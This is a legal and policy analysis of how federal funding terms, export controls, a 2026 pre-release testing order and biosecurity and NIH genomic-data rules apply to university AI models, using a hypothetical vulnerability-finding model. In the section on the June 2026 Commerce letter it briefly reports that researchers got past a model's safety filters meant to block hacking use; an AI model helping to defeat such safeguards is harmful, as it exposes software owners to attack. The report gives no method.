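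The department decides who paid for each part of a piece of software, down to the smallest part that it can practicably separate, such as a subroutine. "Private expense" includes money that the university did not charge to a government contract. This works well for ordinary code, but fine-tuning changes numbers throughout a model. If the university paid for the original training and a defence contract paid for fine-tuning, nobody could separate the two in the final file. The original weights might qualify for restricted rights, while the fine-tuned ones would probably count as jointly funded. The university should keep a copy of the original weights and, before the award, list its claim to them, as the rules require for software it wants to deliver with restrictions.

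The table assumes standard terms and a valid copyright claim.

| Award | Permission to claim copyright | What the government may do with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Not needed | Use and publish it for federal purposes, and authorise others to |
| Civilian contract | Needed, but usually given in advance for university research | Use and adapt it, directly or through contractors, but not distribute it to the public |
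| Defence contract, all government money | Not needed | Anything |
| Defence contract, mixed money | Not needed | Anything internally; government purposes outside, usually for five years |
| Defence contract, all private money | Not needed | Limited use and copying |
| Other transaction | Negotiated | Negotiated |

The government can have rights in a file without having a copy of it. Under both contract systems, the contract has to list what the university must deliver. A laboratory that wants to keep control of its weights should check that list, because it will have little control over a copy in which the agency has unlimited rights.

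### Whether a use restriction can bind the government

A university can usually release its code under a public licence that forbids using it in attacks. That ban generally does not bind the agency that funded the code, because the agency already has rights under the award and does not need the licence. The same is true of a contractor working for the agency, for any use the agency can authorise. To put the model into its own commercial product, the contractor would normally need the university's permission and would have to follow the licence. The exception is when the government has unlimited rights, which allow it to authorise commercial use too.

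Publishing a model with restrictions could widen the Pentagon's rights. The defence rules give the government unlimited rights in publicly available software. Read literally, they would cover jointly funded code that a university posted for anyone to download, even if the public licence forbade harmful uses. The university would then lose the five-year period in which the government may use the code only for government purposes.

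A university that wants to limit what its funder may do with its work has to negotiate before it signs. The defence rules allow special licences in which the government accepts less than its standard rights, though never less than restricted rights for software. The contracting officer does not have to agree to such a licence. A university might get a promise that the Pentagon won't release the weights publicly. A ban on offensive use seems much less likely, since a military sponsor may want the model partly for that purpose.

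Even when the government exceeds its rights, the university's remedy is weak. If the government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, infringes the university's copyright, the university can only sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims. No court can order the use to stop, so the remedy is a poor one for a laboratory that gave its model away and wanted to prevent harm.

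### The flaw-finding model's licence

Suppose the laboratory wants to post its code and weights under a licence that forbids attacks on other people's computers. The university's technology transfer office first confirms that the university owns everything, including the work of the two doctoral students. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, so the office may also want users to accept the terms before downloading them.

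With an NSF grant, the university can then attach the licence without asking NSF, unless the award contains an unusual condition. The ban would apply to companies and private users, but NSF could still authorise another agency to use the code for federal purposes. A cooperative agreement gives the government the same rights, though the program officer may have a say in the release.

If the Department of Homeland Security had bought the research under a civilian contract to study new methods, Alternate IV would normally let the university claim copyright and choose the licence. If the contract was instead for a finished tool to give to the public, the department could stop the university from claiming copyright in the software, and the university could not then use copyright to impose a ban. The department could also restrict the software's release while still letting the laboratory publish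 its paper.

Under a fully funded defence contract, the university would own the copyright, but the disclosure clause could still require it to get approval before publishing. The Pentagon could give the code to any contractor, or publish it without the ban. If the university had shared the development costs under a contract signed in September 2024, the Pentagon could normally share the code outside government only for government purposes until September 2029, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. With an other transaction, the university could ask for a longer period or a narrower licence, but it would have to ask before it knew how capable the model would be.

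## Export controls: when publishing is exempt and when restriction removes the exemption

The licence a university chooses for its model can also determine whether export controls apply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. The regulations generally do not cover material that is already public, or the results of fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. A laboratory that posts its model's weights for anyone to download therefore usually needs no export licence. If it gives the weights only to users it has vetted, it may have to classify the model, check who each user is and sometimes apply for an export licence.

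### How to classify a model

A university's export control officer normally works through these steps:

1. Check the arms rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control items on the US Munitions List. A general tool for finding flaws in commercial software is unlikely to be on it, but a version built for military or intelligence operations might be. The university can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.
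2. Check whether the EAR apply. They cover everything in the United States by default, so the officer looks for an exclusion, such as publication or fundamental research.
3. Find the control entry. The Commerce Control List gives each type of item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99.
4. Check the country, the recipient and the use. EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence, but embargoes, lists of barred organisations and bans on certain weapons uses still apply.
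5. Look for a licence exception, and apply for a licence if none fits.

The export control entries closest to the flaw-finding model took effect in 2022. They cover software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or run outside commands. A model that makes a program crash and then writes a patch is probably not covered, but one trained to turn crashes into working attacks comes much closer to being covered. The related technology entry excludes information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and a licence exception allows many transfers of cybersecurity items. A university that is unsure can ask BIS to classify the model.

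The second step is hard to apply to model weights. The EAR define software as programs, and weights are not programs. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something, and it is debatable whether weights fit that definition. Information that doesn't fit it is not subject to the EAR. But when Commerce wrote a control on weights in January 2025, it put them in the technology part of the Commerce Control List, so a cautious export control officer will assume that the EAR can apply to them.

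### Two ways out of the EAR

The first exclusion is for published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include open libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and public websites. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript, data set or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers, in the United States or abroad, if the researcher intends to make it public once it is accepted.

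The second exclusion covers the period before publication. Technology or software is not subject to the EAR if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research and is intended to be published". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines fundamental research much as NSDD-189 does, but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. This exclusion normally lets foreign students work on unfinished code.

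Both exclusions name software as well as technology, but some institutions read the second more narrowly. Guidance from LBNL, the Energy Department laboratory in Berkeley, mentions software in its summary but applies the exclusion only to technical data. If a university takes that view, its laboratories will have to follow it, even if the regulation allows more.

Some reviews before publication do not affect the exclusion. A technology transfer office can briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, a sponsor can check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, and an FFRDC can put its staff's work through its normal release system. But if a federal sponsor has the right to refuse publication, the results are not "intended to be published" until the sponsor approves release or the restriction expires. A contract that bars foreign citizens from the project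 has the same effect, though a clause that only reminds the university to obey export law does not.

The regulation does not mention a university's own review of research for possible misuse. Researchers are still free to publish if a campus committee can only advise them, but if the committee can forbid release, it is unclear whether they are free to publish while they wait for its decision.

The fundamental research exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. If a company lends controlled source code to the laboratory to test the model on, the code stays controlled, even if the laboratory plans to publish everything it learns.

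### Exceptions for encryption, firearms and arms data

Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless its source code meets a separate condition. Since 2021, this has meant notifying BIS and the NSA only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, so a laboratory that uses ordinary encryption libraries has little to do. The encryption entry also covers some tools for breaking encryption. If the laboratory trained its model specifically to break encryption, the officer should check this entry before anyone uploads the code.

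Commerce also keeps a computer file subject to the EAR after someone posts it online if the file is ready to load into a machine that will produce a firearm or its frame.

The ITAR exclusion is narrower. It protects fundamental research at accredited US institutions of higher learning, and it mentions information but not software. As Oklahoma State University quotes the rule, university research does not qualify if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing, or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply. The ITAR also recognise public release in any form, but only after the responsible government agency approves it. Posting a controlled military tool online without approval could therefore be a violation, whereas posting ordinary dual-use software would exempt it from export controls.

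### The two foreign students

A deemed export happens when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons. Showing someone the code on a screen or explaining it in conversation counts as a release.

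Suppose the two doctoral students on the flaw-finding project are South Korean and Chinese citizens, and neither has a green card. As long as the laboratory does fundamental research and intends to publish everything, both can see the code and weights without a licence. Mayer Brown notes that this generally holds even for nationals of countries that worry the US government.

Now suppose the laboratory decides on 9 March to keep the weights private because the model has become too good at finding flaws. BIS explains in a note to the rule that results become subject to the EAR once a researcher or institution decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. What the students saw before 9 March was not subject to the EAR at the time. From that date, the officer has to classify the weights and any code the laboratory is withholding before the students continue working with them.

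Whether the students need a licence depends mostly on how the model is classified. If it is EAR99, the South Korean student almost certainly won't need one, and the Chinese student probably won't either, unless the student still works for a barred organisation or there is a prohibited use. If the model falls under the intrusion software entries, the officer would have to check the licence exception and might need to apply for a licence for one or both students.

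Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Letting a student in the laboratory use model weights is therefore an export if the weights are technology, as the 2025 entry implies, but not if they are more like object code. The laboratory would do better to assume they are technology, since a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison and BIS can impose civil penalties even for honest mistakes.

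### Four ways to release the model

The table assumes that the laboratory did fundamental research and that the encryption and arms rules do not apply.

| Release | Likely position | Effect on the two students |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may download the weights and pass them on | Published, so outside the EAR | None |
| Use-restricted: the same, but the licence forbids attacks | Probably published | Probably none |
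| Gated: the laboratory approves each user | Subject to the EAR | Officer must classify the weights first |
| Withheld: only the laboratory has the weights | Subject to the EAR | Officer must classify the weights first |

Open release is the easiest case. The laboratory can upload the weights without finding out who will download them, and users in other countries can copy them freely. US sanctions may still restrict direct dealings with particular people or governments.

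Whether a model counts as "published" depends on whether its dissemination is restricted. A licence that lets anyone obtain and share a model, but forbids using it to attack hospitals, restricts use rather than dissemination, so on a plain reading the model is still published. However, such licences often require anyone who shares the model to impose the same ban on the next user, which is arguably a condition on further dissemination. Common open-source licences also attach conditions to redistribution, yet the software industry has long treated programs under those licences as published. No court or public BIS guidance appears to settle the point for AI licences.

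The wording of the licence affects this risk. "You may not use the model to break into computers" is safer than "you may not give the model to anyone in the following countries", which plainly restricts dissemination. A university that wants certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before release.

A gated download page that asks for a name and an email address and then lets everyone in is probably still publication, because the EAR's examples include subscriptions open to anyone who wants them. A page on which the laboratory reads each application and rejects some is different, because the public cannot get the model. Requiring recipients to promise not to share the file has a similar effect, even if the laboratory approves everyone. The laboratory would then have to treat every transfer abroad as an export and check each recipient against the government's lists.

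Storing withheld model weights on a university server does not by itself require a licence, but emailing them to a collaborator in Seoul would be an export. The laboratory can still publish its paper. The note on restricted results applies to the technology or software that the researchers restrict, so withholding the weights should not bring the published method under the EAR as well.

Hosted access falls between the last two. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the EAR if the user receives no technology or source code. Commerce took the opposite view in a letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

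The rules therefore give a laboratory some reason to release a model openly, which it can never undo. That reason can easily be exaggerated, because a model can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and for an EAR99 model the extra work is mainly classification, screening and record-keeping. But a small laboratory may have no one to do that work, and an investigator told that a gated release needs a compliance plan while an open one needs nothing may well choose the open one.

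A short delay is harder to classify. A laboratory might wait 90 days before posting a model's weights so that software companies can fix the flaws the model has found. It intended to publish throughout, but the EAR expressly allow a temporary delay only for patent review. The laboratory would have a stronger case for the exemption if it recorded the release date and the reason for the delay at the start, and gave nobody the power to cancel the release.

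### Enforcement against universities

The best-known export control prosecution of an academic is *United States v. Roth*. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to use plasma to control the flight of drones. A small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, held the main contract. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the project's data, and in 2006 he took related documents to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

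A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence items without a licence. He received a four-year prison sentence. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List.

Roth's case came under the arms rules and involved a weapons project, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a computer scientist who misjudged a gated download. It is more useful as a guide to how a prosecutor might prove intent, which is much easier when a researcher has ignored a written warning from the export control officer.

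Penalties against universities under the EAR have been rare and small. The University of Massachusetts Lowell received a suspended $100,000 penalty in 2013 for sending atmospheric testing equipment to Pakistan's space agency. Princeton agreed to pay $54,000 in 2021 over shipments of animal pathogens. Both cases involved physical goods, and no university appears to have been penalized for posting AI weights or letting a foreign student use them.

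### Source code as speech

A university could also argue that a control on publishing violates the First Amendment. The main precedents are two disputes about encryption in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and courts had too little oversight. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

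Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information about programming. Because code also makes computers do things, the court applied a more lenient test, under which a rule is valid if it serves an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court did not strike down the export rules, which the government had since relaxed, but sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new version.

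*Junger* remains binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Its reasoning fits the laboratory's paper and training code well, but is much harder to apply to weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the author meant, as programmers can with source code. A university could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that releasing them is a normal way to share results. A court might accept that and still allow a narrow control, since preventing cyberattacks is plainly an important government interest. The government would probably find it harder to defend a secret standard, or a licensing system with no deadline and no appeal.

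### Earlier controls on AI

Commerce began in January 2020 with a temporary control on programs specially designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar geographic data. The control applied only to programs with several listed features, including a graphical interface for marking objects in the images. Exporters needed a licence to send them to any country except Canada. Commerce extended the control twice, to January 2023. As usual, the control did not cover published software, so it mainly affected commercial products.

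The next control, entry 4E091, was much broader. Commerce created it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, far more than a university laboratory can normally afford. It excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Commerce reasoned that requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one.

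The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. But the BIS text current in April 2026 still had a section applying 4E091 to weights trained abroad on controlled chips, including versions fine-tuned later. A university lawyer who finds the entry should therefore also check the enforcement policy. The flaw-finding model is unaffected either way, because it is too small for the entry to cover and would be exempt anyway if the laboratory posted it.

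### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, which was particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Claude Fable 5, which had safety filters meant to block that use. Researchers reportedly found a way past the filters. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have either model. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, from Cyber Security News, the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

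BIS calls this an "is informed" letter, because it informs one company that a licence requirement applies to it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. BIS had not previously used one to ban access to a commercial AI model worldwide.

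Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also let BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but they raise several objections:

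- The military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, and the letter applied to every foreign person in the world.
- Technology has to be information for developing, producing or using something. The letter did not identify what the models were needed to develop, produce or use.
- BIS had long treated remote access as outside the EAR. Congress was considering a bill to give it that power, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

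Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce on 18 June whether it had followed the 2018 Act's public notice and interagency process for emerging technologies. They also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability and remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

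Commerce eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June, which let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), ending the restrictions after 18 days.

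Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and had already sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. There appears to be no published ruling. Because Commerce withdrew the order, the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and the legal questions may stay open until Commerce sends another letter.

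A university could receive such a letter too. Suppose the flaw-finding laboratory takes the cautious course of offering hosted access to hospitals and utilities, some of them abroad. The model would be subject to the EAR, and Commerce could order the university to cut off every foreign user and both foreign students. If the laboratory had posted the weights instead, the military intelligence power would not apply, because it covers only items subject to the EAR. Commerce might try to use the 2018 Act before the upload, but the university would answer that the model came from fundamental research and was about to be public. An order issued after the upload would have little practical effect.

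### Whether the pre-release framework reaches universities

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), created the government's voluntary process for testing models before release. It told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and the NSA's director to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for that decision. If a model is covered, the government gets 30 days with it before the developer offers it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

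The order refers to "AI developers" and does not mention universities, so it does not prevent a university from taking part. The details are in a framework that the administration showed to major AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Press reports suggest that the framework has little to do with universities. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as covering closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, with neither term clearly defined. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that open-weight models were exempt. The next day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding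 AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

If those reports are right, the framework does not cover the flaw-finding model once the laboratory decides to post the weights. A hosted version could in theory be covered, but a university model is unlikely to be state of the art overall. It might still be unusually good at the one skill the NSA tests, but the laboratory could not tell whether it meets the threshold, because the threshold is classified.

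A university could ask the government to review its research without necessarily losing its export exclusion. Under the EAR, research that goes through voluntary government review still counts as intended for publication if the researchers release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. The harder problem would be continuing work during the review. Nolan reports that the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments and limit access by the developer's own employees. A company can reassign its engineers for a month, but a doctoral student finishing a thesis might have no other project.

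The process may also be less voluntary than it sounds. On the day Commerce partly lifted the Anthropic restrictions, another developer limited its launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the system amounts to "de facto licensing". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, objects that only companies have seen the rulebook, so the public cannot judge it. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put the work under civilian leadership.

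The order could affect university laboratories more directly through funding. It directed the White House budget office to determine whether any federal grant money could go to applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. The flaw-finding laboratory would be an obvious candidate. The order sets no conditions on releasing the results, so release would depend on the terms of the award.

### Should export controls cover open weights?

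Supporters of export controls on published model weights have a good argument. The exclusion for published material makes sense for information that is already widely available, because a licence can no longer keep it from anyone. A laboratory that posts new weights creates that situation itself, quickly and irreversibly. Commerce already keeps some controls on encryption and gun files after they are published. Gun files are the closer comparison because, like model weights, they let people without the underlying skill produce something dangerous.

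The main argument against controlling open weights is that other countries publish them too. Nolan notes that open models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are uncomfortably close to the best American ones. If a user can already download an equally capable model from China, export controls on American universities do nothing for security and discourage research. In its 2024 report on open weights, the NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting them, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

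This argument is strong for a model no better than those already available, but much weaker for one clearly ahead at a dangerous task. A specialised university model might be ahead at such a task even if its general abilities are modest. Delaying release by a few months could then be worthwhile, because defenders could use the model to fix flaws before attackers got it.

A control would also burden research inside the laboratory. If published weights became subject to the EAR, the fundamental research exclusion would presumably have to change as well, or universities would continue to rely on it. Foreign students might then need licences long before a model was finished, when nobody could say how capable it would be. Many American AI laboratories depend on those students. A rule based on computing power would exempt nearly all university work, but would miss a small model built for hacking.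 A rule based on tested ability would be better targeted, provided that the government published enough of the test for a laboratory to tell whether its model was covered.

As a smaller change, Commerce could leave open weights uncontrolled and state that a university does not lose the fundamental research exclusion merely because it limits access to a model for safety reasons, at least for students and staff already on the project. A laboratory could then withhold its weights or restrict access to them without reconsidering who may work on them. Some universities would probably be tempted to describe commercial secrecy as a safety measure, so BIS would need to ask for a written risk assessment and publication of the underlying method.

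## Biological models: pathogen research policy and controlled genomic data

Most federal funding terms are the same across research fields. Biology is the main exception, because agencies ask in advance whether an experiment could make a pathogen more dangerous, and can refuse to fund it. The flaw-finding laboratory would never encounter these rules, but a group that trains a model on DNA sequences would. That group might also have to follow the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, sets for data from human volunteers. The pathogen rules barely affect AI models, but the NIH data rules can stop a laboratory from releasing weights at all.

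### The 2024 policy on dual-use research

Dual-use research of concern is life sciences research whose results someone could use, with little or no modification, to do serious harm. In May 2024 the White House science office issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) to replace three older policies. It created two categories:

- Category 1 covers work with listed pathogens and toxins that experts would reasonably expect to have one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Reviewers must also judge that someone could misuse the results.
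- Category 2 covers work likely to create, use or transfer an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or to bring back an extinct one.

An investigator whose project might fall into either category had to notify the funding agency and the university. The university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people that included biosafety expertise, then decided whether the project belonged in one. If so, the committee weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The university had 30 days after its review to report the decision and 90 days to send the plan. The agency was supposed to finish its own review within another 90 days, and a department-level panel also examined Category 2 work. The experiments could not begin until the agency approved the plan.

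The plan had to cover how the researchers would communicate their results, so an ordinary grant could limit what a university published about a pathogen. The penalty for ignoring the policy was unusually broad, because an agency could cut off the project and deny future funding for other life sciences research at the same university. This gave biologists there a reason to care whether their colleagues complied.

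The policy did not require any of this for purely computational work. It encouraged universities to review research, whoever funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. Reviewers would consider whether the work should go ahead and how to share its results and data, but universities faced no penalty for skipping the review.

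### The May 2025 order and the policy that followed

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. NIH's definition of this research, which the University of Maine quotes in its compliance guidance, covers work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or places without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest.

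Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety practitioners' views of the 2024 policy, say the government quickly rescinded it. The science office did not approve the formal replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), until 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
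| Research covered | Listed pathogens and toxins, and potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent |
| Most dangerous work | Allowed if the agency approves the plan | No federal funding |
| Borderline work | University and agency review | Review by one independent body for the whole government |
| Penalty | Loss of current and future funding | Loss of current funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
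| Purely computational work | Universities encouraged to review it | Not prohibited, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved |

For every life sciences proposal, investigators must now state in writing whether the work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Agencies are also supposed to state in each award that compliance is material to payment, which makes it easier to bring a False Claims Act case over a wrong answer.

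Much of this system does not exist yet. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days (until 17 November 2026) to issue guidance, and another gives them 180 days (until 16 January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps existing projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed the pause and included no NIH guidance.

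### Whether the new policy covers AI models

The policy largely leaves researchers free to develop models and software, and even to use them to design new biological agents, as long as the work stays on a computer and involves no entity of concern. The exception for entities of concern covers research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person. A Chinese doctoral student working in California would not trigger this exception, but a co-author at a listed institute in China could make the project ineligible for federal money.

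The policy does apply when researchers propose to build what a model has designed. If a laboratory trains a model to design viruses and asks NIH to pay for building some that might be dangerous, the independent body has to review the project, and the laboratory needs a plan that may limit transfers of technology and information. Reviewers could perhaps use that plan to restrict the weights. A laboratory that trained the same model but built nothing could post the weights without outside review.

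The second laboratory still has paperwork to complete, because the policy's definition of life sciences includes bioinformatics. But it would nearly always answer "no", because the policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research "with a biological agent", and a model is not a biological agent.

On biological models, universities face lighter expectations under the 2026 policy than under the 2024 policy. The new policy drops the advice to review risky computational work and directs the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to draw a clear line between high-risk research and purely technical studies. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping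 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is not meant to impede publication. A draft NIH biosafety policy (2026) would extend committee review to more kinds of research, but only research that handles biohazards in a laboratory.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation paid for a workshop on publishing computational biology, which drew 250 people from universities, companies, journals and agencies. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records that participants spent the second day on options for assessing and overseeing the risks.

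### Models trained on controlled human genomes

NIH's controlled-access repositories hold genetic and related data from research volunteers. To use them, a researcher applies for a specific project and agrees not to pass the data on. On 28 March 2025 NIH explained how those terms apply to AI in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), notice NOT-OD-25-081. It treats a generative model trained on the data, including its weights, as a "data derivative", so the limits on sharing the data extend to the model:

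- Approved users may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share the model or its weights only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.
- They may not enter controlled data into public AI tools.

The data use agreement imposes these duties, so they should bind a laboratory even if a private donor paid for the training. After a project closed, the laboratory could still publish a paper about its model but would have to delete the weights, so nobody could rerun the original model to check the results. The notice does not define "generative", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model that only estimates a person's risk of disease. A public model fine-tuned on controlled genomes would presumably be a derivative, while the original would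 stay public.

NIH is concerned that generative genome models can memorise their training data. These models learn to predict missing or upcoming letters of DNA. Sometimes a model learns a particular person's sequence closely enough to reproduce part of it, especially if the sequence is rare or appears many times in the training data. Someone with the weights can make unlimited attempts to extract such sequences. A subtler method, membership inference, tests whether a model predicts a known person's DNA unusually well. If it does, that person was probably in the training data, and if the data came from a study of people with a certain illness, the test has revealed a diagnosis. Removing names gives limited protection because a genome can identify its owner and, to some extent, the owner's relatives.

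How often this would happen with genomes is less clear. NIH asked for evidence on 30 May 2025 in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), which describes the restriction as a temporary pause. The request cites work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training text from commercial language models, but that work is only limited evidence about DNA. NIH also asked which techniques would reduce leaks. One candidate is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Comments closed on 16 July 2025.

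In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would require controlled access for 11 kinds of human data, including genomes, health records and scans of the face or head. The draft sets no terms for releasing generative models, but it does discuss imputation servers, which fill in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel. NIH asked whether approved users should be able to run such servers on controlled data, provided that they protect against attacks and a federal agency funds or operates the server. Hosted access to a generative model could work the same way.

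The medical informatics association AMIA (2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. Comments on the draft closed in March 2026, and NIH was still considering it in late November. NIH does not appear to have published the guidance it promised in the original notice, so the temporary pause has lasted more than 20 months.

The rule on controlled genomic data is one of the few federal rules that plainly restrict model weights, and it applies because of the training data, not the risk of misuse. A laboratory must keep a harmless model of heart disease private if it trained the model on controlled genomes, but it can post a model trained on public sequences from dangerous viruses. The December draft would not change that, because it excludes research that involves only non-human data.

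However, an agency that held sensitive pathogen data could adapt NIH's method of restricting the weights through its agreement with data users. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has asked Congress to create a process for deciding which sensitive biological data sets should be available only through managed access. Managed access would work best for data that are not yet public.

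### What happened with Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2 made their main safety decision without a federal rule requiring it. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built the genome model with the chip company NVIDIA and university researchers. NVIDIA reports that Arc began in 2021 with $650 million from its founding donors and gives scientists several years of funding so they can spend less time writing grant applications. Training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, according to Drug Discovery News' *AI model trained on 100,000 species learns to read and design genetic*, and few university laboratories could pay for that much computing.

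Federal grants may have supported some of the academic researchers, but the agencies probably had little influence over the release because so much private money and computing power was involved. The developers published a preprint in early 2025, before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The NIH genomic rule was not an obstacle either, since the developers released their training data in full, which they could not have done with controlled-access genomes.

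Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, as they had with the first Evo, and then tested whether the exclusion had worked. ScienceBlog reports that the model did poorly on sequences from those viruses and, on some tasks, no better than chance. The developers kept bacteria-infecting viruses, which have medical uses. Researchers have since used genome models to design complete bacteria-infecting viruses, and 16 of the designs, about 5.6%, worked in the laboratory.

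Those experiments show how broad the 2026 policy's wording is. It defines a biological agent as a microorganism that can harm a human, an animal, a plant or any "other living organism", which on a literal reading includes a virus that kills only bacteria. Changing the range of bacteria that such a virus infects is one of the seven outcomes the policy lists. The research would count as dangerous only if it could also have serious consequences for society, so most of it should be allowed. A cautious university might still send it for review.

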